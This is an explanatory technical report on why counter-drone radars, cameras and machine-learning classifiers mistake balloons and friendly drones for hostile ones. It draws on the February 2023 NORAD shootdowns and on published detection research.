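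### Speed filters

An object moving towards a radar raises the frequency of the echo, and one moving away lowers it. This Doppler shift equals twice the object's speed towards or away from the radar, divided by the wavelength. Hills, trees and buildings produce almost no shift, so radar designers filter out echoes below a chosen speed, which removes ground clutter and much else that moves slowly.

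Filtering out small, slow, low-flying objects is sensible for a radar meant to find aeroplanes, but it works badly for finding drones because small drones fit that description, as *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time* points out. The filter also responds only to motion along the radar beam. *μDopplerTag* (2026), a paper on marking drones so that radars can recognize them, notes that Doppler filtering excludes drones that hover or fly across the beam.

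Suppose a radar filters out everything approaching it at less than 3 metres a second. If a drone flies past at 15 metres a second, at an angle of 85 degrees to the beam, it approaches the radar at only 1.3 metres a second, so the filter removes it. The filter keeps a balloon that drifts straight at the radar on an 8-metre-a-second wind.

An operator can lower a counter-drone radar's speed threshold to catch hovering drones, but will then catch more balloons and birds. The filter cannot tell them apart from drones because it uses only speed, and some drones fly no faster than a balloon drifts.

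### The three objects of February 2023

North America's air defences faced the same trade-off on a much larger scale. On 27 January 2023, the US military's Pacific command alerted NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, to a Chinese surveillance balloon near Alaska. The balloon crossed both countries before an F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) describes how US fighters destroyed three more objects within the next eight days.

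| Date | Place | Altitude | Description at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Off Deadhorse, Alaska | 40,000 feet | Cylindrical, silvery grey, the size of a small car, no visible propulsion |
| 11 February | Yukon, Canada | 40,000 feet | Cylindrical, top quarter metallic, the rest white, a 20-foot wire with a package below |
| 12 February | Lake Huron | 20,000 feet | Octagonal, with strings hanging down and no visible load |

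After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted some of the "velocity gates" its radars use to filter objects by speed, so that smaller objects would show up. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, explained this at a briefing on the evening of the third shot, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). FlightGlobal reports that the radars also filtered by size and altitude, and that all these filters were meant to stop wildlife and clouds from raising alerts. In PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects*, Major General Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian air force officer, said radars have filters because raw data can overwhelm the people who watch it.

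A change of radar filter would produce the same cluster of detections even if the four objects were unrelated. Melissa Dalton, the assistant defence secretary at the briefing, said the better radar picture might at least partly explain the increase. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, told reporters that there was "some sort of pattern" and that seeing four objects in so short a time was no coincidence. Radar has many balloons to detect. A Chinese diplomat protesting against the first shot cited a World Meteorological Organization figure of nearly 1,000 instrumented weather balloons a day worldwide.

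The objects were hard to track even after radar had detected them. On 11 February fighters searched near the Montana border for what became the Lake Huron object but found nothing before dark, and then the radar operators lost it. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but had not confirmed it. He expected radar-guided missiles to be less likely to hit the objects because their radar cross-section was so small, so the pilots fired heat-seeking ones, which Glesby and Lackenbauer price at about $400,000 each.

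These mistakes differed from the one at Fort Bliss, where the crew reportedly believed the balloon was a cartel drone. In 2023 the commanders knew they had not classified the objects. VanHerck saw no hostile act or intent, so he could not fire on his own authority, and political leaders made the decision. Dalton cited the risk to airliners, the objects' paths near sensitive military sites, and "an abundance of caution". Better classification might have changed that decision, but the risk to airliners would have remained even if everyone had agreed the objects were balloons.

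#### What the objects were

The Yukon object was suspected to be a hobby balloon with the call sign K9YO-15. The Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, an amateur radio group, had launched the balloon near Chicago in October 2022. Scientific American describes it as silvery, 32 inches wide and costing less than $15, with a 10-gram load that included a radio tracker, a solar panel and a long antenna wire. It was on its seventh trip around the world when contact ended on 11 February, the day the Yukon object was shot down.

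The evidence suggests that the object shot down over Yukon was the club's balloon, but doesn't prove it. Scientific American puts the balloon's last contact near the border between Alaska and the Yukon. The club's account, Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade's *A statement from the NIBBB on current events*, places it near Hagemeister Island, off south-western Alaska. That is more than 1,000 kilometres from where the F-22 fired, though high-altitude winds can carry a balloon that far in a day. The object's wire and package fit the hobby balloon well, but its "cylindrical" shape and mostly white colour fit less well. A Canadian air force report from that month raised the possibility of a hobby balloon, according to CTV News' *Canada's air force took video of object shot down over Yukon*. Club members told NPR (2023) that it was too soon to say.

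Searchers never found the wreckage of the object near Whitehorse, in the Yukon. Major General Chris McKenna, who commands the Canadian region of NORAD, told Altman (2026), in *Canadian NORAD Commander On What It Will Take*, that it was "a balloon, either research or a state actor", and that he did not know which. Some later coverage wrongly attaches his remark to the object off Alaska.

The evidence on the Lake Huron object is better. On 22 May 2026 the Pentagon released a 46-second infrared video of the shot. Trevithick (2026), in *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s*, describes a roughly spherical object, with a line hanging below it, that bursts when the missile strikes. The Pentagon confirmed to Trevithick that the video shows the Lake Huron shot. AARO, the Pentagon office that examines unexplained sightings in the air, is more guarded in its official entry, *DOW-UAP-PR071*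 (2026). It says the video is "likely" from a US military infrared sensor, warns that many files in the same collection lack a documented chain of custody, and does not say what the object was.

In CTV News' *Police in Canada collected wreckage after object shot down over Lake Huron*, Canadian police confirmed that they also collected debris from the lake's shore. In an email that Trevithick quotes, police described a module from a company that sells weather monitoring equipment, but said its link to the shootdown was uncertain. A Canadian air force report suggested that the object was a weather balloon launched from Michigan. A balloon is therefore by far the most likely explanation, and a weather balloon is a reasonable guess.

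These accounts include no comparable picture of the Alaska object. The main 2026 claim about it comes from Sean Kirkpatrick, who ran AARO until December 2023. In a talk in April, he said that the fighters had shot down "Balloons" and that he had told Congress so in a briefing. Trevithick reports the remark from a recording or account of the talk that others had posted online. Kirkpatrick's claim deserves some weight because his old job gave him access to the evidence, but he published none of that evidence with the claim.

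### What rotor blades add to the echo

The clearest radar difference between a drone and a balloon comes from the drone's rotors. Each blade adds its own Doppler shift to that of the drone's body, an effect called micro-Doppler. For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a blade tip moving at 100 metres a second produces a shift of about 6.7 kilohertz (2 × 100 / 0.03), upwards as the tip approaches the radar and downwards as it recedes. The body of a drone flying at 10 metres a second shifts the echo by only 0.67 kilohertz. A balloon has no rotors, so its echo stays close to a single frequency, slightly blurred as the balloon sways.

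A bird's wings also move, but much more slowly than a drone's rotors. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024), a survey of plans to use mobile phone masts as radars, finds that their radar echoes differ enough to tell birds from drones reliably if the radar can resolve fine differences in frequency. The survey adds that most of the literature simulates the echoes with signals designed for radar, and nobody yet knows whether phone signals would work as well.

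Rotor blades are small and usually plastic, so their echo is weak. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time* cites a measurement that puts it 20 to 25 decibels below the echo of the drone's body, or between a hundredth and about a three-hundredth of the power. Detection range varies with the fourth root of echo power, so a radar that can just detect a drone's body at 4 kilometres can detect its blades only out to somewhere between 0.95 and 1.3 kilometres under the same conditions. From there out to 4 kilometres, the drone's echo shows no rotors, like the echo of a foil balloon.

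The radar beam also has to stay on the drone long enough to record the flashes from its rotors. A two-bladed rotor 24 centimetres across, with tips moving at 100 metres a second, turns about 133 times a second. Its blades produce a brief flash each time they are square to the beam, which happens twice per turn, or every 3.8 milliseconds. A radar that sweeps a 2-degree beam around the sky every two seconds keeps that beam on the drone for only 11 milliseconds. In that time it receives about three flashes from each of the drone's four rotors, which overlap, and it cannot separate frequencies less than about 90 hertz apart. It must also sample the echo more than 13,000 times a second to measure frequency shifts of 6.7 kilohertz in both directions.

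Eleven milliseconds is even less useful for recognizing a bird. At five wingbeats a second, a bird completes only about a twentieth of a beat while the beam is on it. Its wings appear still, so the radar can't use their motion to tell it from a balloon. Some radars can hold the beam on one object for longer, but that leaves less time to search the rest of the sky.

When a drone hovers directly above a radar, its blades produce little Doppler shift because they sweep across the beam instead of moving towards and away from the radar. A fixed-wing drone may also glide with its propeller stopped, so that the blades produce no shift of their own.

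Research from 2025 and 2026 aims to extract more information from the micro-Doppler echo of a drone's blades. *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2025) uses the echo to assess how much weight a drone carries. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) addresses several moving targets at once, but its starting point is earlier experiments in which small drones and birds had similar radar cross-sections. It treats micro-Doppler as one useful feature alongside sound and images, rather than a complete answer.

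*μDopplerTag* is the most explicit that the natural signal is too weak. It describes putting reflective stickers on the plastic blades to strengthen the echo, with a different pattern for each drone, and training a neural network on indoor and outdoor recordings to tell the drones apart. The method needs the owner's cooperation, so a government could use it to mark its own drones but not a smuggler's. Because the network distinguishes tagged drones from one another, its results are also little help in estimating how often a radar would mistake a balloon for an untagged drone.

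A strong rotor signal is thus good evidence of a drone, but the lack of one is hard to interpret without knowing the distance. Suppose, for illustration, that at 500 metres a radar detects rotors on 95% of drones and wrongly reports them on 1% of balloons. Finding no rotors at that distance multiplies the odds that the object is a balloon rather than a drone by about 20. At 3 kilometres, where the same radar might detect rotors on 5% of drones, finding none multiplies those odds by only 1.04. If a system shows "no rotor signal" without the distance, the operator could seriously misread it.

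### Subtracting the wind

A free balloon drifts with the wind. If the radar has tracked an object long enough to know its speed and direction, the operator or the software can subtract the local wind from that velocity to get the object's motion through the air. The result should be close to zero for a balloon and 10 metres a second for a drone flying at that airspeed, regardless of the wind.

The test is especially good at identifying a hovering drone on a windy day. An object that stays in place in a wind of 8 metres a second is either using power to hold its position or tied to something, so the test would misclassify a tethered advertising balloon as a drone.

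Most of the difficulty is in knowing the wind at the balloon's height. A weather station on a 10-metre mast may record 5 metres a second while the balloon drifts at a height of 200 metres. By a common rule of thumb for open country, wind speed increases with the seventh root of height, which gives about 7.7 metres a second at 200 metres. If the software subtracts the mast reading, the balloon appears to be flying under its own power at 2.7 metres a second. Wind also changes direction with height, and warm air rising over a desert makes it gusty. Measuring the wind at several heights with a weather balloon or a laser instrument reduces this error.

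The radar's measurements are also imperfect. Doppler gives only the speed along the beam, so the software has to calculate the full velocity from successive positions. If each position is off by 10 metres and the software compares two taken 5 seconds apart, the speed can easily be off by 2.8 metres a second. Combined with the error in the wind, the total is nearly 4 metres a second. A drone moving slowly through the air or hovering on a calm day would fall within this margin. Tracking the object for longer reduces the error, as long as the object doesn't turn and the crew has the time.

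Even a perfect wind test, which compares an object's motion with the wind, only helps to classify the object and can't show whether it is harmless. VanHerck said the 2023 objects moved essentially at the speed of the wind, which was strong evidence that they were balloons. But the Chinese balloon also drifted with the wind for much of its journey, and it carried surveillance equipment and a propeller for steering. For the party balloon near Fort Bliss, a good wind test could have corrected the specific error that officials describe, but no public account mentions whether the crew did one.

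### Listening for a radio link

Many counter-drone systems also use receivers that transmit nothing and instead search for radio signals between a drone and its pilot, such as steering commands or video. These receivers provide a valuable check on the radar because they measure something different. If a signal matches a known drone link and comes from the same direction as the radar track, the tracked object is much less likely to be a balloon.

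Failing to detect a radio signal is weak evidence that an object is not a drone. A drone can follow a stored route without any radio link, or receive commands through a thin optical fibre that it unreels behind it. It can also use the mobile phone network, where its traffic is hard to distinguish from that of ordinary phones. A hill may block a drone's signal, or the drone may be out of the receiver's range. Some receivers compare signals with a library of known drone signals, which may not include a new or home-made link.

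The number of drones jammed on the border doesn't show how rare radio-silent drones are. The drones that jammers turned back must have depended on a radio link. The count leaves out any that flew without one, because cutting a link could not have stopped them. It therefore can't be used to judge how likely a silent object is to be a drone.

A radio signal does not prove that an object is a drone, either. The balloon K9YO-15 carried a transmitter, and weather balloons routinely send their readings by radio. A party balloon transmits nothing, but software can mistakenly attribute a nearby drone's signal to it. If the receiver's bearing is off by 3 degrees, the error at 2 kilometres is about 105 metres. With a drone flying that far from the balloon, the software could merge the drone's signal with the balloon's radar echo and report a single drone at the balloon's position.

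## Why cameras and trained classifiers make the same mistake

After a radar reports a possible drone, crews can point a camera at it to check. A quadcopter and a foil balloon are easy to tell apart at 50 metres, but crews want to stop drones much farther away, where the object may be only a few pixels wide. The software that labels those pixels has often not been trained on balloons.

### How little the camera records

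The width of an object in pixels depends on its size, its distance and the angle that each pixel covers. A drone 0.35 metres across, seen from 2 kilometres away, spans 0.35 / 2,000 radians, or 175 microradians. If each pixel covers 50 microradians, the drone is 3.5 pixels wide, and a balloon 0.4 metres across at the same distance is 4 pixels wide. A laser rangefinder lets the software convert pixels into metres and rule out a distant airliner, but not the balloon, which is about the size of a drone.

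In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army scientist, worked out how much detail people need to make out a military target. His results, converted to pixels, mean that a target must be 2 pixels across for observers to detect it about half the time, 8 to recognize it and 13 to identify it. In Johnson's terms, recognizing a target means telling what kind of object it is and identifying it means telling which model it is, so neither reveals who owns it.

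| Distance | Width of drone in pixels | Width of balloon in pixels | What Johnson's rule allows about half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 14 | 16 | Telling the model |
| 875 m | 8 | 9 | Telling a drone from another kind of object |
| 2 km | 3.5 | 4 | Noticing that something is there |
| 3.5 km | 2 | 2.3 | Barely noticing it |

These figures overstate the camera's performance, because Johnson counted pixels across the target's narrower dimension, and a quadcopter seen from the side may be only 10 centimetres tall, which spans only one pixel at 2 kilometres.

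Software also struggles with small objects. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, measured how often a detection program missed drones of different sizes in thermal video. It missed 71% of drones smaller than 8 by 8 pixels, 45% of those up to 16 by 16, and 34% of those up to 32 by 32. The miss rate rose to 69% for drones up to 96 by 96 pixels, probably because the training video contained so few that large.

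The software may also discard detail that the camera recorded. Many detectors first shrink every image to 640 pixels across, so a drone 12 pixels wide in a 4K frame ends up 2 pixels wide. In *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025) reduced this loss by also cutting each frame into four overlapping pieces and analysing them separately. With this method, the same drone would be 3.6 pixels wide.

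#### Night, haze and heat

An ordinary camera needs light, while a thermal camera works in the dark because it records the heat that objects give off. Thermal pictures are usually coarser, partly because thermal cameras use longer wavelengths. Any lens blurs a point of light over an angle of about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the lens. For a 10-centimetre lens, that angle is 6 microradians in visible light and 122 in long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera with that lens could not make full use of 50-microradian pixels.

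Wide-view thermal cameras record far less detail. *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* (2026) describes a camera array near Las Vegas that covers the whole sky at about 1,400 microradians per pixel. At that resolution, a 0.35-metre drone is one pixel wide at 250 metres and an eighth of a pixel wide at 2 kilometres.

A drone's motors and battery are warm, while a balloon has no heat source, so a thermal camera should distinguish them well at close range. Farther away, the drone's warm spots merge into one blob. Aluminium film gives off little heat and reflects its surroundings, so a foil balloon reflecting the warm desert floor can look warm against a cold sky. In mid-wave infrared, reflected sunlight can make the balloon look even warmer.

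Thermal contrast can also vanish when an object and its background reach about the same temperature, which engineers call thermal crossover. In Lenhard and colleagues' test, the program missed 38% of drones without thermal crossover and 65% with it. It missed 22% of drones against the sky and 68% in urban scenes.

Haze lowers the contrast between object and sky without changing how many pixels the object covers. Hot air over a desert bends light unevenly, which smears a small object across neighbouring pixels and makes its outline shimmer.

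### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a program that takes in data about an object and gives a score to each kind of object on a list. YOLO, a family of programs that many drone researchers use, both finds objects and classifies them. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program resizes the image to a fixed number of pixels.
2. Layers of numerical filters turn the pixels into features, such as edges, bright spots and simple shapes. The program sets these filters during training, by adjusting them until its answers match the labels that people gave to thousands of example images.
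3. For many positions in the image, a final layer proposes a box around a possible object and computes a score for each class.
4. The program discards boxes that score below a threshold and merges those that overlap.

A classifier for radar tracks uses different data, such as speed, height, turns and echo strength, but it also produces a score for each class.

Many classifiers convert raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw scores, the share for class i is

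pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a classifier knows four classes and someone gives it an image of a balloon:

| Class | Raw score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 | 83% |
| Bird | 1 | 11% |
| Aeroplane | 0 | 4% |
| Helicopter | −1 | 2% |

The classifier's shares must add up to 100% across the classes on its list, even though the list has no entry for a balloon. Here most of the total goes to "drone", because a compact object without flapping wings looks more like a drone than like any of the other three classes.

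Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the 83% is not by itself strong evidence of a drone. If every raw score were 5 points lower, so that "drone" scored −2 and "helicopter" −6, the shares would be the same. An object that matches "drone" well can get 83%, and so can one that matches every class poorly but "drone" least poorly.

The percentage can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the object is. In a simple network whose raw scores are proportional to image contrast, doubling the contrast doubles the scores and raises the drone's share from 83% to 98%. A balloon glinting in the sun could therefore get a more confident wrong label than a dull one.

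Engineers call this kind of classifier closed-set because its design assumes that every object belongs to a class on its list. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which deals with drones' radio signals, points out that this assumption fails in real airspace because new and modified drones keep appearing. It also fails for balloons, kites and plastic bags.

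Recent YOLO-type detectors can partly avoid this mistake because they score each class separately and can report nothing if every score is low. But a detector also learns what to ignore from its training images. Lenhard and colleagues' program had only one class, drones, and could treat everything else as background, yet it still repeatedly marked aeroplanes as drones.

How a classifier mislabels an object that fits none of the classes it was trained on depends on what those classes are and which features it uses. For example, a classifier that uses rotor signals in radar echoes might label a balloon as a bird rather than a drone, since neither balloons nor birds have rotors.

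No public evidence shows which classifier, if any, labelled the balloon near Fort Bliss or the CBP drone near Fort Hancock. Even a perfect classifier would have labelled the CBP aircraft a drone.

### Do the training images include balloons?

Most public collections of labelled images leave out balloons. *AOD 4* contains 22,516 images of aeroplanes, helicopters, drones and birds. Haque (2026), in *UAV_SMID*, offers 13,928 images in five classes, the fifth being bombs, and presents them as a way to reduce false alarms. *YolovN-CBi* (2025) trains its detector on 20,000 images of drones and 8,000 of birds and aeroplanes.

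UAVData is the only dataset in this literature with a balloon class. *The Aircraft Context Dataset* (Steininger, 2021) describes it as covering balloons and six types of drone. It is unclear whether UAVData is publicly available. Armies and manufacturers may have their own balloon images, but they have not published any.

Some class lists confuse an object's type with its purpose. *SynDroneVision* (2024) describes a 776-image dataset for detecting drones that carry dangerous loads, with separate classes for "drone" and "malicious drone".

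Training images can also lack distant drones. The drones in *A dataset for multi-sensor drone detection* (2021) were never more than 200 metres from the camera, because the pilots had to keep them in sight. With the camera in the example above, a 0.35-metre drone is 35 pixels wide at that distance, but only 3.5 pixels wide at 2 kilometres. A classifier trained on such images has therefore been trained on few examples of the blobs that drones become at long range.

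### What the benchmarks found

Researchers have put far more work into telling drones from birds. *Drone vs. Bird Detection* (Coluccia, Fascista and colleagues, 2021) describes the main competition, the Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge, which began in 2017 at a workshop in Lecce, Italy. For the third edition, in 2020, the organizers provided 77 training videos and 14 test videos. Most of the labelled drones were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Birds were the main distraction, though the organizers did not label them individually. Of the 23 teams that asked for the data, three submitted valid results.

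Entrants have to draw a box around each drone in each frame. The organizers accept a box if its overlap with the correct one is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. This test is harsh for tiny objects, which partly explains the poor scores on small drones. If a box 3.5 pixels square is off by one pixel both sideways and vertically, the overlap is only 34%, and the organizers count both a false alarm and a missed drone. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of weather and drone detection, therefore also reports results with the threshold lowered to 25%.

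The challenge also allows tricks that would not work at a border. Laroca and colleagues report that the 2023 runner-up estimated how many drones each video contained and kept only that many of the highest-scoring boxes in each frame. They chose not to copy this because that count may not hold throughout a live video stream.

Their own entry finished among the top three in 2025. They trained a YOLO model on 70 of the challenge's videos and three other datasets, and pasted cut-out drones and birds into the training images for variety. They tested it on the remaining seven videos using average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more drones with fewer false alarms. The model averaged 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it analysed only whole frames. Scores for individual videos ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. These figures may be optimistic, because the team had moved videos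 between the training and test groups partly in response to the model's results.

In one video of a drone in front of a rocky hillside, the program's score fell from 0.74 to 0.50 when it also examined enlarged pieces of the image, because distant rocks and plants looked like small drones. The researchers sometimes made the same mistake when they looked at those pieces themselves. They also tried a second classifier to weed out false alarms. It removed many, but it also rejected so many real drones that overall performance fell.

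The errors may be mostly false alarms. *Drone recognition using deep learning methods* (2026) compared classifiers whose only possible outputs were "bird" and "drone", and found that the main error was labelling a bird as a drone.

#### New places, new cameras

Detectors often perform much worse on images from a different camera or place than those they were trained on. Researchers measure performance by precision, the share of alarms that are real drones, and recall, the share of real drones that the detector finds.

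Lenhard and colleagues trained a detector on CST, a thermal dataset that includes birds, aircraft, vehicles and pedestrians as distractors, then tested it on unseen CST videos and two other datasets. *SimD3* (2026) similarly trained a visible-light detector on computer-generated scenes with birds as distractors, mixed with real images from the DUT-AntiUAV dataset.

| Study | Test images | Precision | Recall |
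|---|---|---|---|
| Lenhard and colleagues | CST, new videos | 97% | 46% |
| Lenhard and colleagues | Hamburg, both cameras | 97% | 36% |
| Lenhard and colleagues | Hamburg, InfraTec camera only | 90% | 7% |
| Lenhard and colleagues | LRDDv3, filmed from the air | 2% | 0.1% |
| *SimD3* | DUT-AntiUAV | 90% | 73% |
| *SimD3* | LRDD | 55% | 37% |
| *SimD3* | VisioDECT | 42% | 37% |

The collapse on LRDDv3 is an extreme case, probably in part because that dataset shows heat in false colours while the training images were grey. But the display format can also change when an army buys a new camera. *SimD3* also shows that an improvement on one dataset may not carry over to another. A change to the network raised recall on DUT-AntiUAV from 58% to 73%, but recall on VisioDECT stayed at about 37%.

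Some failures came from the recording equipment. Lenhard and colleagues' program sometimes marked characters in the camera's on-screen text as drones. In another video, the camera adjusted its contrast automatically and the program lost a drone that was still clearly visible.

These recall figures count individual frames. A program with 46% recall can miss fewer than 54% of drones, because a drone that stays in view for five seconds at 25 frames a second gives the program 125 chances to find it. The precision figures come from videos with many drones, and precision would be lower where hostile drones are rare. None of these experiments reports results for balloons, so they don't show how often a camera system would mistake one for a drone.

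### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add balloons to the classes the classifier is trained to recognize. A team could photograph foil balloons at the distances where the detector will be used, in sun, cloud and darkness, with several cameras. This is cheap and would probably help a lot with ordinary party balloons. *YolovN-CBi* takes a related approach, adding background images from the site where the detector will work.

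There will always be objects that nobody thought to include in a classifier's training data. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines. The system misclassified 1.1% of other objects as birds and 0.7% of birds as something else. The test site was close to an airfield, and the false alarm rate rose significantly when the researchers included images of paragliders.

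#### Rejecting the unfamiliar

Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an object "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) formally defines the goal as training a classifier only on known classes, then having it label every object from those classes correctly and all others "unknown". A common method measures how close an object's features are to those of the training examples and rejects the object if it is too far from all of them.

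A classifier can do well on known objects and still fail to reject unfamiliar ones. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) trained classifiers on simulated radar echoes from two quadcopter models, a fixed-wing drone and birds. They then added a racing drone and a six-rotor drone that the classifiers had not been trained on. Their preferred version labelled 91% of the known objects correctly. They measured rejection as the probability that the classifier rates a random unknown object as less familiar than a random known one. This version scored 0.56, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

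In a separate test with only the racing drone held out, the same approach scored 0.25. The program usually rated the unknown drone as more familiar than the objects it had trained on. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more weight on their features' ability to separate the two unknown drones from each other, which was almost perfect. That is useful for cataloguing new drones, but only after something has flagged them as unknown. The data were simulated and included no balloons, which may be easier to reject than another drone with rotors.

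With a strict rejection limit, the classifier labels unusual hostile drones "unknown" along with the balloons, and the crew then has to decide what to do about an unknown object.

#### Confidence that means something

A classifier is calibrated if its percentages match how often it is right. About 80% of the objects it labels "drone, 80%" should be drones. Raw scores often aren't calibrated, and some aren't meant to be. When Laroca and colleagues' program loses a drone for a few frames, it fills the gap with an estimated box and gives that box half the average confidence of the detections before and after the gap. Halving the confidence is a sensible engineering choice, but the resulting score isn't an estimate of the probability that the box contains a drone.

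Engineers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. They choose the constant by comparing scores with correct answers on a separate set of images. With a constant of 2, the balloon's 83% drops to 58%. "Drone" is still the top answer, but an operator who saw 58% would have more reason to look again.

Calibration holds only for a mix of objects like the one the engineers used to measure it. If that set had no balloons, the 58% score is unreliable for balloons. Hostile drones may also be much rarer at the border than in the test images, which would make even scores that were well calibrated on those images too high.

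#### Watching for longer

Observing a target for longer helps if the extra frames bring new information. Suppose a classifier is right about 70% of single frames. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over nine frames would be right 90% of the time. But successive frames of a balloon look much alike, so a program that classifies the first one as a drone will probably make the same error on the next eight, and voting won't correct it.

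Motion is more informative, including how an object's motion compares with the wind. *Sequence Models for Drone vs Bird Classification* (2022) found distant birds hard to tell from drones without a sequence of images, so it added a video classifier to the detector. Changes in brightness can help even when the object has no visible shape. *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* measured how fast objects in a military video flickered and found that the rates matched the wingbeats of birds. It also tested the method on flying animals filmed near Las Vegas, and measured patches of empty sky beside each one to make sure the flicker did not come from the camera.

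A camera can measure flicker only up to half its frame rate. Wingbeats, at roughly 3 to 12 a second, are slow enough for ordinary video. A two-bladed rotor turning 133 times a second could flicker 266 times a second, which takes more than 532 frames a second to measure. The narrow-view camera in BlueHalo's published LOCUST design can run at up to 2,500 frames a second. It might pick up rotor flicker if the blades change the brightness of such a small image enough, but BlueHalo's brochure doesn't describe a test of this.

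### Why a second sensor may not help

Sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors, works best when the sensors fail for different reasons. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* describes a case where the visible camera was out of focus and only the thermal camera found the drone. An earlier paper on the same kind of system, *Real-Time Drone Detection and Tracking With Visible, Thermal and Acoustic Sensors* (2020), traced most of the cameras' false alarms to insects and clouds. According to Laroca and colleagues' summary, requiring two sensors to agree significantly reduced these false alarms.

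Distance is harder to overcome because it degrades every sensor at once. *Combining Visible and Infrared Spectrum Imagery using Machine Learning* (2020) found that its two-camera system still had trouble telling drones from birds at long range because their heat signatures look similar at low resolution.

A radar and a camera will make the same mistake more often if both do worse at long range. Suppose each mistakes 20% of balloons for drones. If their errors are independent, both misidentify 4% of balloons. Now suppose half the balloons are close, where each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, and half are far away, where each is wrong 39% of the time. Each sensor still misidentifies 20% of balloons overall, but if their errors are independent at each distance, both misidentify about 7.6%, almost twice as many.

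A radar cue can make the camera more likely to repeat the radar's error. The cue directs the camera and may also lead the software or the operator to expect a drone. Engineers may lower the camera's detection threshold near a radar contact, or limit the software to choosing among types of drone. An operator who has already seen the word "drone" on the map may also need less convincing. If the radar mistakes 20% of balloons for drones, and the cue raises the camera's error rate for those balloons to 50%, both sensors misidentify 10% of all balloons. The screen then shows two sensors in agreement, although the camera's result depends partly on the radar's.

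Passing on only the object's position avoids this particular problem. *MODISSA* (2021) describes a vehicle whose laser scanner finds an object and points visible and thermal cameras at it. A separate program then classifies the object as a drone or a bird. In the paper's tests, the combination reached a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 96.5%.

A classifier that can only choose between drone and bird cannot identify a balloon, and adding sensors does not help if they have no balloon category either. In the 2020 system, both cameras could report an aeroplane, bird, drone or helicopter. The microphone could report a drone, a helicopter or background noise. A receiver for the position signals that aircraft broadcast could report an aeroplane, drone or helicopter, or no data. A silent balloon without a transmitter would produce "background" from the microphone and "no data" from the receiver.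 If the cameras reported "drone", none of the four sensors had a "balloon" category to report instead.

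## Why a friendly drone can look hostile

The object that soldiers shot down near Fort Hancock was a friendly drone, not a balloon like the one near Fort Bliss. Soldiers often cannot tell from a picture whose drone it is, because both sides may fly the same model. In Ukraine, for example, both armies fly the DJI Mavic, a Chinese-made quadcopter.

Friendly and hostile drones can also use the same radio frequencies. In Sandboxx's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, the Ukrainian drone operator Dimko Zhluktenko explains that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drone shares frequencies with Russia's Zala, so jamming one also jams the other. A receiver that checked only the frequency could not tell them apart.

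Crews therefore need information from the drone's owner. The drone can respond to a coded signal or broadcast its identity, or its owner can share its position during the flight or announce the flight in advance. Any of these methods can confirm that a drone is friendly. Without confirmation, the crew has to decide whether the drone is hostile or a friendly one that failed to identify itself.

### Coded questions and replies

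Identification friend or foe (IFF) works by radio. An interrogator, often mounted with a radar, sends coded pulses towards an object. If the object is a friendly aircraft, its transponder computes the correct reply from a secret key that both sides loaded beforehand, and transmits it. As Inside Unmanned Systems' *Identify Friend or Foe Transponder Receives DoD Certification* notes, the exchange also gives the aircraft's bearing and range, so software can match the reply to a radar track. A reply from 10 kilometres away arrives about 67 microseconds after the interrogator sends its pulse, plus a fixed delay inside the transponder.

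Military Embedded Systems says military IFF combines encryption with spread-spectrum transmission, which uses a wide band to make the signal harder to detect or jam. In Mode 5, the current NATO version, the correct reply also changes with time, so an enemy gains little by recording one and playing it back later.

NATO requires Mode 5 on crewed military aircraft, but fitting it to small drones is harder. sUAS News' *Implementing Mode 5 IFF Transponders Into Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), which reads like a supplier's guide, lists civil transponder modes and antennas covering both the ground and the sky among the minimum requirements. A drone whose only antenna is on its belly may not receive an interrogation signal from above, because its body blocks the signal.

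Weight is no longer the main obstacle to fitting small drones with identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders. Armistead (2018), in *Small/Micro Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Transponder Survey*, looked for models that could suit small drones and found that the smallest weighed a few ounces. Shephard Media's *DoD approves miniature IFF transponder* reports that the Pentagon certified the ZPX-B, which weighs 53 grams and uses 3.5 watts. If a 1-kilogram quadcopter can hover for 40 minutes on 120 watts, carrying this transponder would cut the flight to about 36 minutes, because the transponder draws power and the wattage needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5.

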